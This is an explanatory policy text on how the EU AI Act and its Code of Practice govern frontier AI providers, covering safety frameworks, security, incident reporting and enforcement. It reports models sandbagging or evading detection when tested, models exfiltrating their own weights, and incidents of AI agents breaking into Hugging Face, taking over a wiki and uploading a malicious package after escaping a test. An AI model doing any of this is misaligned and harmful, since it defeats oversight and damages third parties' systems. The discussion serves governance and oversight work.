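OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of the framework it prepared under the Code. When OpenAI (2026) published it in May, the company said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The summary follows the Code's structure closely but differs in some of the details:

| Subject | The Code | OpenAI's public summary |
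|---|---|---|
| Specified risks | Assess all four | Covers all four |
| Risk tiers | Measurable tiers for each of the four | Three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control; none for harmful manipulation |
| Safeguards | Describe what each tier would require | Describes safeguards in general |
| Safety margin | Appropriate to the risk | Has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out |
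| Time until the next tier | Give an estimate | Gives no estimate |
| External evaluators | Required, with two exceptions | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
| Six-monthly report update | Can skip if capabilities and behaviour have not changed | Can skip if capabilities have not "materially" changed |

Some of these gaps may exist only in the summary, because the AI Office receives the full framework. That is unlikely to explain the missing tiers for manipulation, since OpenAI describes its approach to that risk as "exploratory". The company argues that monitoring after release works better against influence campaigns than testing beforehand. This is sensible as a point about safeguards, because testing a model alone would not reveal the many coordinated accounts that a campaign depends on. But the Code lets companies replace tiers with other criteria only for risks outside the list of four,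 so on the public evidence OpenAI does not yet follow the Code on manipulation.

The wording on outside evaluators may understate what OpenAI does. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in November 2026 it began letting four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, carry out assessments from inside the company. Whether this meets the Code's requirement depends on whether the organisations test each new model for each systemic risk before release.

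Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, from December 2025, also uses tiers. It covers cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control and sabotage by AI, but not harmful manipulation. Anthropic wrote it for a Californian law, so the framework it gave the AI Office may still cover manipulation. But neither company has published tiers for manipulation in these documents, which suggests that it is the risk developers know least how to measure.

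### Where the procedure can fail

The most basic weakness is that companies set their own tiers. Company A could have put tier 2 at 40% instead of 20% and released its model without safeguards. The Code requires companies to justify their tiers, but *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticises it for giving them too little guidance on turning such requirements into a working system. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that many companies' frameworks do not explicitly connect a model's capabilities to their real-world effects.

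Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that companies do not have to disclose that what they count as "safe", and when they stop testing, are choices they could have made differently. She proposes a public taxonomy of these choices. Her criticism is too broad for signatories, which must explain their acceptance criteria to the AI Office, but she is right that companies do not have to disclose these choices to outsiders. A reviewer should ask what harm a model just below each tier could do, and check the changelog for any tier that changed shortly before a launch. GovAI also advises linking each threshold to a named response, so that a company cannot cross a threshold and then decide to do nothing.

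Even well-chosen tiers are of little use if the tests underestimate the model. Elicitation is the work of drawing out everything a model can do, for instance by giving it better tools, more time or extra training. The Code requires testers to match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model. Suppose company A let its model attack each network only once. A real attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent 14% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be:

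1 − 0.86^10 ≈ 78%

That is far above the 50% at which tier 3 begins. The true figure would probably be lower, because the model would keep failing on the hardest networks, but company A would not know without testing. A reviewer should check how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use, and whether its scores were still rising when the testers stopped.

Some models can also tell when they are being tested. A model might then behave better than it normally would, or deliberately do badly at a dangerous task (sandbagging). The Code requires companies to minimise this risk with state-of-the-art techniques, but existing techniques may not be good enough. In OpenAI's tiers for loss of control, a tier 2 model can reliably evade detection across many kinds of evaluation, including monitoring of its written reasoning. A model that had reached tier 2 might therefore be able to hide that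 it had.

Reviewers can read the sample transcripts, and ask for more, to see whether the model's output mentions that it might be in a test. They can also compare its behaviour in tests and in ordinary use, and see whether the results change when the tests are more realistic. A transcript that doesn't mention testing is only weak evidence that the model didn't detect the test, because transcripts do not always show what influenced a model's answers.

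The full assessment can also come too late. The Code covers development and internal use, but before launch a company can mostly rely on lighter evaluations at points it chooses, such as after a certain amount of training. The UK government's AI Security Institute warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further than the Code, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. A reviewer should therefore check whether the company's chosen points come before the stages of training most likely to produce dangerous abilities.

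People who work for the company that wants to release a model decide whether it is safe enough. The Code divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles: overseeing how the company manages it, managing it directly, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving independent assurance that it is adequate. The European Commission's study of these rules concentrates on this division as the part most in need of clarification. A company can satisfy the Code by following a template in which the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or products, but that executive does not need a veto. At OpenAI, for example, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can reject its recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee.

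The dates in a Model Report can reveal this kind of pressure. If a company finished training on 1 October and launched on 15 October, its evaluators cannot have had 20 business days with the final version before launch. The company might have tested an earlier version thoroughly, but it would need to show that the last stage of training did not make the model more dangerous. The report must also describe how the company decided to launch the model, so the AI Office can ask whether anybody advised against it and who overruled them.

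## Securing the model and reporting serious incidents

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, because a developer's safeguards are of little use once someone has stolen the model's weights. Providers must also track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office.

### The security goal and the main measures

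The Act does not define "adequate". Under the Code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces, a signatory first sets a security goal that names the attackers its defences are meant to stop. The goal must cover at least two groups:

- Non-state external threats: outside attackers, such as a criminal gang, who are roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals. They have several months, up to €1 million for the operation and extensive hacking infrastructure, but no existing access to the company.
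- Insider threats: people with access to sensitive resources, such as a disgruntled employee or a spy whom the company has hired. This group also includes AI models that copy out their own weights, and accidental leaks.

The security commitment lasts until the company publishes the model's weights or securely deletes them. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

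To protect stored weights, the company keeps a register of every device and location that holds a copy, and is alerted if anyone copies them to a device it does not manage. It encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, and allows only staff who need access into its data centres. It also makes the weights harder to extract, for example by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that use them. If the weights take up one terabyte and the limit is one megabyte per second, copying them out takes almost 12 days, which gives the security team time to notice.

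The company must explicitly authorise each person and program with access to the weights, and review these permissions at least every six months. It runs background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change the weights. It also runs the model in a sandbox, isolated from other systems, to guard against the model itself.

The Code is less strict about outside testing. Companies need independent security reviews only if their own expertise is inadequate, which they may be badly placed to judge. They must also hire or assign people to attack their systems as an intruder would, and reward outsiders who find flaws in public-facing systems, though only "as appropriate". A company can replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective if it justifies the change in its Model Report.

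### Attackers outside the goal

The minimum goal does not name state intelligence services. A company must add any other attackers it expects, considering its models' current and expected capabilities, but it largely decides which attackers to expect.

The Code's description of outside attackers closely matches the third of five categories in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, which the Code cites as guidance. The two higher categories cover state operations, the highest involving about 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. RAND concluded that protecting weights against the most capable attackers would take much more investment over several years.

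The limit was therefore defensible in 2025, when a stricter rule might have required something no company could deliver. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats the chapter as a minimum standard of practice. It should be treated only as a minimum, because the models that could do the most damage if misused are also the ones a government would most like to steal.

The Code also measures attackers' capabilities in terms of human labour. A gang with a model that finds and exploits flaws by itself could do the work of far more than ten experts for less than €1 million. The Code does not make clear whether the minimum goal still covers such a gang.

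Some companies may not meet even the lower standard. The Scientific Panel told the Commission in October that leading developers were building increasingly powerful models with inadequate cybersecurity, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the Act, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

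- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm notes that many of these terms are vague or undefined and that industry has widely criticised them. The definition also refers to AI systems, although Article 55 applies to models. The word "indirectly" helps connect the two, because a model can contribute to harm that a product causes.

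A bigger problem is that the list omits cybersecurity breaches. Stolen weights may not hurt anybody for months, and the theft itself is hard to classify as serious harm to the developer's property. The Code sets a deadline for reporting serious breaches, including the theft of weights, but it gives the Act's definitions priority over its own. A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, could argue that it does not have to report a theft. A signatory would find that harder to argue because it agreed to the deadline.

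*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI was required to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, but that future incidents may fall outside the reporting duty. Herbosch is a member of the Scientific Panel.

### Deadlines and contents

The Act requires providers to report "without undue delay", in the words that act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes. The Code turns this into deadlines, which run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

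| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The company can miss these deadlines only in exceptional circumstances. They are shortest where a quick warning could still limit the damage, which may be why a company has more time to report a death than a theft.

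In its first report, the company gives the dates of the incident, describes the harm and the people affected, and sets out the chain of events. It identifies the model involved and provides the available evidence of the model's role. It also explains what it has done in response and what it recommends the authorities do, and notes anything it does not yet know.

Until the incident is resolved, the company sends an interim report at least every four weeks, with corrections and new information. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution. It adds a root cause analysis, including any safeguards that failed, and any related patterns the company found while monitoring the model.

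All the reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a reporting template based on the Code's list of what reports should contain (Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*). The Code does not require companies to publish the reports or share them with other developers, who might have the same weakness. The EU rules also do not require an independent external investigation (GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*).

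### A theft discovered on a Monday

Suppose that company A, a signatory to the Code, gets an alert on Monday 1 March 2027 that somebody has copied a very large file from a server that holds its model's weights. By evening its security team thinks theft is likely, and on Thursday it confirms the theft. Company A should count its reporting deadline from Monday, because the Code's deadlines also apply when a company suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was involved.

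| Date | What company A does |
|---|---|
| Saturday 6 March | Sends the first report, even if it does not know who took the weights |
| Saturday 3 April | Sends an interim report, because the incident is still unresolved |
| Tuesday 20 April | Finishes its corrective measures, which resolves the incident |
| Saturday 19 June | Sends the final report at the latest |
| June 2032 | Can delete its last records of the incident, unless another law requires it to keep them |

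The five days include the weekend. The Code specifies "business days" for some other deadlines but not for this one, so company A should not wait until Monday 8 March.

Under the Code, company A can resolve the incident while the thieves still have the weights. An incident is resolved once the company has adopted measures to repair the harm "if possible", and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. Company A could close the gap in its defences, assess what the thieves could do with the model and warn the authorities. It would then stop sending interim reports, although the danger might last for years. The AI Office should look closely at any theft that a company resolves quickly.

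### When a provider knows

The Code does not specify whose knowledge counts as the company's, or how sure that person must be. Lawyers can look to the parallel duty for high-risk systems in Article 73. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the deadlines for those systems start when the provider knows of a potentially serious incident and has established that its system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The provider can file an incomplete report first. The European Commission (2025) has drafted guidance on Article 73, but the draft expressly leaves out the duty for general-purpose models.

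A company can know about an incident before it knows that its own model was involved. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Under the Code, OpenAI's deadline would start on 16 July only if OpenAI already knew of its models' role. This gives companies a reason not to investigate thoroughly. To counter it, signatories commit to searching for incidents in sources such as police and media reports, social media and research papers.

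### Near misses, customers' products and tests

A near miss is an event that could have become a serious incident but did not, such as when a model tries to copy out its weights but a network block stops it. Companies do not have to report near misses separately, but a near miss can require a signatory to reassess its framework or update its Model Report, and the AI Office receives the updates. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes this as a second tier of tracking that the Act does not mention. This tracking is much slower than incident reporting because the company only has to finish the update within a reasonable time.

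When a customer's product causes harm, the model provider that must report it may be the last to find out. Suppose a court finds that company B's hiring tool ranked women below equally qualified men, in breach of EU equality law, and that the bias came from company A's model. Read literally, the definition of a serious incident covers this case, because its fundamental rights category does not require the infringement to be serious.

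From December 2027, company B will have to report such incidents to a national authority under Article 73. Until then, only company A has a reporting duty under the Act, and its 15-day deadline starts when it learns of its model's role, which could be months after the judgment. Signatories therefore commit to telling customers and users how to report incidents. If company A supplied both the model and the tool, it would eventually have both duties. Latham & Watkins advises companies in that position to align their reporting processes.

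The most disputed question is whether the Act covers incidents during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so if a model escaped and affected the EU market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also argues that the Act may cover models that companies never release.

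In the Commission's view, company A would not have to report an unreleased model for taking over a simulated network, but would if the model broke into a real company in Lyon. The duty to report is less clear if the victim is in California. The Act's exemption for research and testing gives company A a fair argument for not reporting, but the Code's signatories have agreed to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", and the Code does not limit this to harm in the EU.

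### How many incidents reach the AI Office

The Commission does not appear to have published a count of the reports it has received. At least two notifications are public, both from OpenAI. One concerned the Hugging Face breach, which Californian officials said was below their state's reporting threshold. The other was a serious incident report about a dormant German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over. Hennis doubts the wiki incident met the Act's definition, since nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has disclosed when the company filed the report.

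OpenAI may have filed the report partly because reporting carries less legal risk than it seems to. Under the Code, a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". A company that reports a doubtful case also avoids having to explain later why it didn't.

The Scientific Panel is concerned that many incidents go unreported, according to Euronews. The panel has not given a number, but some evidence supports its concern. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI developers and the companies that the developers' agents had breached. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU. Some of those incidents may have been too minor to report, but the Commission's need to ask suggests that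 notifications had not given it complete information.

Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that companies now decide how, when and what to report. This is less true in the EU than elsewhere, because EU law requires companies to report serious incidents and sets deadlines. But the company still decides first whether an event qualifies, and the AI Office can't easily challenge that decision if it never hears about it.

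### Protection for whistleblowers

Apart from the provider itself, its employees may be the only people who know about a serious incident. In July 2025, the experts who wrote the safety chapter asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated channel for whistleblowers, and the Office opened one that November. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is open to anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models. They can send reports and documents anonymously in any EU language, then answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

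The AI Office confirms receipt of a whistleblower's report within seven working days and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). According to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), three designated staff members receive all reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI, which supports whistleblowers in AI companies, advised on the channel's policies and says it cannot verify how they work in practice.

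Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation, such as dismissal. They need reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true, but not proof. AIWI explains that this protection depends on having a contract under EU law. An engineer in California can use the reporting channel but cannot rely on the directive if their employer fires them, although US securities law may help in some cases. Many of the engineers most likely to see an unreported incident at an American developer therefore lack the directive's protection.

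The Code only partly closes this gap. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include reminding staff of the company's whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against people who report systemic risks to the authorities. A signatory that fired the Californian engineer would have to explain the firing to the AI Office, but the engineer could not use the Code to get the job back. Reporting anonymously may not protect the engineer much either if only four people knew about the incident.

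## Obligations of providers outside the EU, and delayed EU launches

Most companies that train the most capable models are American or Chinese. The rules apply to them just as they do to European companies once they place a model on the EU market. A foreign company can avoid the rules only by keeping its model off that market, and its customers can make that difficult.

### When a foreign company is covered

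A provider does not need an office, a server or a paying customer in the EU to be covered. The guidelines of the European Commission (2025) give examples of how a model can reach the market:

| Route | When the model reaches the EU market | Who the provider is |
|---|---|---|
| Online interface (API) | When customers in the EU can first send requests to the model | The developer |
| App or chatbot | When the developer launches its app in the EU | The developer, which is also responsible for the app |
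| Cloud platform | When the platform first offers the model to EU customers | Normally the developer |
| Download | When the developer uploads the weights to a public site for download in the EU | The developer, not the site |
| Customer's own servers | When the developer first supplies a copy to a customer in the EU | The developer |
| Another company's product | At the latest, when the product goes on sale in the EU | The developer, unless it has clearly excluded the EU |

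Article 2 of the Act applies more widely to AI systems than to models. In the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, it also covers foreign companies whose systems produce output used in the EU. If a consultancy in New York uses an AI tool to write a report for a client in Paris, the rules for systems may apply. The rules for models do not apply on that basis alone, because nobody has supplied the model to the client.

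Downloads are the hardest route to judge. The guidelines treat an upload to a public site as a typical way of reaching the EU market, so a developer that wants to stay outside the rules should block downloads from the EU. But the guidelines also refer readers to the Blue Guide, the Commission's general handbook on product rules, where the test for online sellers is whether they target customers in the EU. A Chinese developer that uploads free weights with instructions in English could say that it targets nobody in particular. The training summaries from DeepSeek and other Chinese developers suggest that these companies accept that the rules apply to them.

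### When a customer brings in an excluded model

Suppose company A, in California, supplies a model to company C, in Texas, which builds it into a design app and sells the app in Spain. Even if company A has never dealt with a European customer, the Commission considers it the model's provider from the day the app goes on sale in Spain, unless it has excluded use of the model in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must also cover products that contain the model. In that case, company C becomes the provider.

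Company C would then have to document a model it did not train and summarise training data it has never seen. If the model had systemic risk, company C would also have the heavier duties. The guidelines let a company that modifies a model document only its own changes, but they include no similar relief for a company that builds an excluded model into its product. Company A would have little reason to help, because it had forbidden the sale. In practice, company C would have to choose another model or stay out of the EU.

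Company C might have a defence in court, however. Article 3 defines a provider as a company that develops a model or has it developed. Company C did neither, and the Commission's guidelines cannot extend the Act's definition. The Commission's aim is still sensible, since otherwise nobody would be responsible for a model that people in the EU use every day.

The same reasoning would probably make a company in Milan the provider if it obtained an excluded model against the developer's terms and used it in a tool for its own staff. The guidelines do not discuss this case.

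### The authorised representative

Before placing a model on the market, a provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it by written mandate. This gives the AI Office somebody within reach. Under Article 54, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the mandate must allow the representative to:

- check that the provider has written the technical documentation and met its duties under Article 53 and, where it applies, Article 55
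- keep the documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the model goes on the market
- give the AI Office the information it needs to check compliance, if the Office gives reasons for its request
- cooperate with the authorities on any action they take over the model, including when it is part of another product

The AI Office can write to the representative in addition to, or instead of, the provider. The representative can also file the provider's notifications, incident reports and Model Reports, according to the European Commission.

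A representative that has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. This duty may be a weak check on providers, because the provider chooses the representative and Article 54 does not require the two to be independent. An American developer's Irish subsidiary could serve as its representative, but would be unlikely to report its parent. An outside law firm would be freer to report a client, but would lose the client and may know only what the client has shown it. Article 54 also sets no deadline for replacing a representative that resigns.

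Providers of open-source models without systemic risk do not need a representative. CEPS (2026), the Brussels think tank, argues that enforcement against DeepSeek showed that the requirement achieves little once people can copy a model's weights. CEPS is right that a representative cannot recall files from thousands of computers, but DeepSeek may not have needed a representative for its R1 model, because R1 has a permissive licence and its training compute was probably below the systemic-risk threshold. If so, the exemption limits the requirement at least as much as copying does.

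### Why companies have delayed or withheld launches

In July 2024, Meta decided to withhold multimodal versions of Llama, its family of downloadable models, from customers in the EU. Multimodal models can process images or other media as well as text. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reports that Meta blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". The dispute was about data protection, not the AI Act, which was about to enter into force. According to OODA Loop, which repeats part of the Axios report, Meta was concerned about how to train on European customers' data while complying with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Meta wanted to use public posts from Facebook and Instagram.

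Two other facts support this explanation. First, Meta still offered its larger text-only model, with 405 billion parameters, in the EU. That model was the one above the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, so a company trying to avoid the Act would have withheld it first. Second, Engadget's *Meta will withhold multimodal AI models from the EU amid regulatory uncertainty* (2024) reported that Meta still planned to launch the multimodal models in the UK, which has similar data protection law. Meta complained that EU regulators took longer to interpret the law.

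Meta put the restriction into its licence terms. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* records that when Meta released Llama 3.2, the download site Hugging Face displayed a notice that Meta had disallowed access in the EU. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* still withholds rights to the multimodal models from people who live in the EU and companies based there. Meta gives no reason in the clause. It released Llama 4 in April 2025, four months before the model rules began to apply, so the AI Act could have contributed to the restriction by then, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

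Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that the restriction still allows a company based outside the EU to build a product on these models and sell it to customers in the EU. The company may also use developers in its EU office to do the work. Company C could therefore hire engineers in Milan to build an app on Llama 4 and sell it there, even though company B may not use the model in its own products.

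These terms probably do not keep Meta outside the AI Act either. To stay outside it, the Commission requires a developer to exclude use in products intended for the EU market, which Meta expressly allows. Meta is therefore probably the provider of any multimodal Llama model that reaches the EU inside somebody else's product. It could not rely on the open-source exemption, because the guidelines do not allow even security checks to discriminate unfairly by country of origin.

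In June 2024, Apple announced that it would hold back its new AI features, called Apple Intelligence, from the EU, a step that Axios compared with Meta's. Apple blamed a competition law, the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to let rivals' products work with their own. It argued that this requirement could weaken its users' privacy and security. The Commission had not ordered Apple to withhold the features, and Apple released them in the EU the following spring.

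The most abrupt loss of access resulted from a US order rather than EU law. In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models on national security grounds. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that Anthropic disabled a less powerful version of its Mythos model that it had released more widely, while some early testers kept access to a preview of Mythos itself.

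None of these cases shows that the AI Act kept a model out of the EU. The Act could still have caused delays that went unreported, because a company could postpone a launch by a few weeks to finish its safety paperwork and never mention it. Meta and Apple had an interest in blaming regulation, whatever other reasons they had.

### How the EU got access to Mythos

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos could outperform humans at finding and exploiting security flaws. It limited the preview to about 200 organisations, including the US government, through its Project Glasswing programme. Most of the first partners were American, but the UK's AI Security Institute could also test the model, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

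EU institutions had no access to the model, although it had found flaws in software that European banks and governments use. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that 30 members of the European Parliament called in May for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access. The Next Web also reported similar demands from euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice.

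The Commission could not yet compel Anthropic to cooperate. Its spokesperson said it would ensure access "if needed" once its enforcement powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, likewise told Parliament that access to models would become mandatory where necessary.

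Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that Anthropic had agreed at the end of May to let ENISA join Glasswing. The two sides still had to agree on terms, including how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems and, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, secure arrangements on the European side. The US order then shut ENISA out. On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that the agency had access to a later version, Mythos 5, and was testing it.

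Anthropic was therefore not solely responsible for the delay, but OpenAI gave ENISA access faster. ENISA received GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, and had earlier received GPT-5.6-Cyber (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). It did not get the newest version of Anthropic's model, Mythos 5.1 (Techzine, *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*). Nobody has disclosed which safeguards were active in the version ENISA is testing.

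ENISA got access to the model by agreement. Article 55 sets out what providers must do, while the Commission's power to evaluate models comes from Article 92, and there is no sign that it used that power here. The Next Web therefore overstates the Act's role when it presents ENISA's access as one of the first clear examples of Article 55 at work. The prospect of compulsion may have helped secure the agreement, but the Commission has not said so.

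In July, the European Commission (2026) announced that it would work with ENISA on a blueprint for access to advanced models for cybersecurity, and that it planned to have an EU evaluation capacity operating in 2027. Until then, how quickly European bodies can examine a new model themselves will probably depend heavily on its developer.

### Whether a limited release counts

Article 3 sets no minimum number of customers, so a provider can place a model on the market without offering it to the public. If even one company in the EU received Mythos through Glasswing in the course of Anthropic's business, Anthropic probably placed the model on the market that day.

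The Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Anthropic could reply that the preview was an exempt test, but Glasswing's partners were looking for flaws in software that people already use. Anthropic would have a better argument about ENISA, because giving a public agency a model to examine looks less like commercial supply.

A release limited to American partners is harder to classify. CEPS names Amazon, Apple and Nvidia among those with early access, and all three sell products in the EU. If one of them used Mythos to secure those products, the Commission could argue that this was internal use essential to a product. The guidelines do not make clear whether a customer's internal use would bring the developer under the rules.

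The wider release in June may matter more. If the less powerful version came from the same pre-training run as Mythos and was available in the EU, the Commission would normally consider them one model. Anthropic could not then keep the restricted version outside the rules by selling only the less powerful one in Europe.

A model can also do harm in places where people cannot use it. The day before the Commission confirmed ENISA's access, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 had reached the open internet during a misconfigured test and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library that programmers in the EU also use. The model rules apply mainly when a model is supplied to the EU market, so they are poorly suited to one that could damage European systems without being on sale there.

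### The US government's objections

The US government has objected to the cost of EU technology rules and to their effect on American companies. In February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and said the US would not accept foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. In April, the US mission to the EU asked the Commission to pause the AI Act. In August, President Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits on countries whose digital rules he believed discriminated against American technology.

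The Commission replied that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate business on its territory, and that its rules apply equally to all companies. This is mostly correct for the model rules. Article 2 makes no distinction by nationality, and Mistral has the same duties as OpenAI for a model above the threshold. The burden still falls mainly on American companies, because they train most of the largest models. The only duty specific to foreign providers is to appoint a representative, which costs a large developer very little and is needed because the AI Office cannot easily reach a company in California.

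When the US order cut Europeans off from Anthropic's models, the Commission made its own complaint, saying that export controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). ENISA's access in September suggests that the US had lifted or relaxed the order by then.

American pressure has not changed which companies the rules for general-purpose AI models cover. In the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council amended other parts of Articles 2 and 3 but kept the definition of "placing on the market" and the rule that providers are covered wherever they are located.

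## How the AI Office investigates and penalises providers

The Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models range from informal talks to fines. The table lists them in order of severity.

| Power | When the Commission can use it | What the provider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | Before it requests information, access or measures | Explain its practices or offer commitments |
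| Request for information | When it needs information to assess compliance | Ask for more time |
| Evaluation of the model | When the information it has is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks | Object to the choice of outside expert |
| Required measures | To make the provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, or when an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk | Offer binding commitments instead, if the model has systemic risk |
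| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | When "necessary and appropriate" | Respond first, unless the matter is urgent |
| Fine | After an intentional or negligent breach | See the file, answer the preliminary findings and go to court |

The Commission can skip some of these steps. For example, it can fine a provider without evaluating its model. But it can evaluate a model to check compliance only if requests for information have not produced enough, and it can demand safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation.

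### What can start a case

The AI Office can open a case on its own initiative, often after an incident report, a whistleblower's message or a news story. The Scientific Panel and downstream providers can also formally ask it to act.

The panel can send a qualified alert if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk (RGPD, *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel*). A simple majority of the members must agree (Springlex, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, 2025), so an alert needs the support of at least 31 of the 60 experts. The Commission may then use any of its powers after informing the AI Board, but it doesn't have to. No alert appears to have become public.

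A downstream provider can complain that a model's provider has breached Articles 53 to 55. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks complainants to show that they build on the model, give reasons and attach evidence if they can. Company B in Milan could use this channel if company A refused to tell it how consistently the model scores Italian CVs. It could not complain anonymously, which may deter a small company that depends on its supplier. The Commission promises to handle complaints confidentially but sets no deadline for doing so. If the complaint leads to formal proceedings, company B can give its views before the Commission closes them.

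### Dialogue and requests for information

The AI Office "may" hold a structured dialogue before it requests information, access or measures, so a provider has no right to one. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers during the dialogue to reduce a risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action, according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page.

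The Commission can send a provider a request for information without suspecting a breach. The request can cover the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required, a deadline, and the fines for a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer. A provider's lawyers or its EU representative can reply, but the provider remains responsible for what they write. The Commission can also request information that the Scientific Panel needs for its own work.

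Mätzler reports that the AI Office called its first formal requests "Simple request for information". Under the Act's new rules for AI systems, a company can choose not to answer a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct. Article 91, which covers models, does not distinguish simple requests from others. According to Euractiv, if a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. But the Act allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91, so a provider that ignored the first request would be relying on the Commission to follow this practice.

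### Testing the model

The AI Office must consult the AI Board before it evaluates a model. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask for access to a model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state while it runs. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. Each request must suit the purpose of the evaluation.

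Suppose the AI Office doubts company A's finding that its model can take over only 14 of 100 simulated networks. It could demand the version that does not refuse requests, give the model ten attempts at each network instead of one, and connect it to better hacking tools. It could also make company A switch off any logging that would record these tests. Otherwise, the company could see what the AI Office was looking for and train its next model to do well on the same tests.

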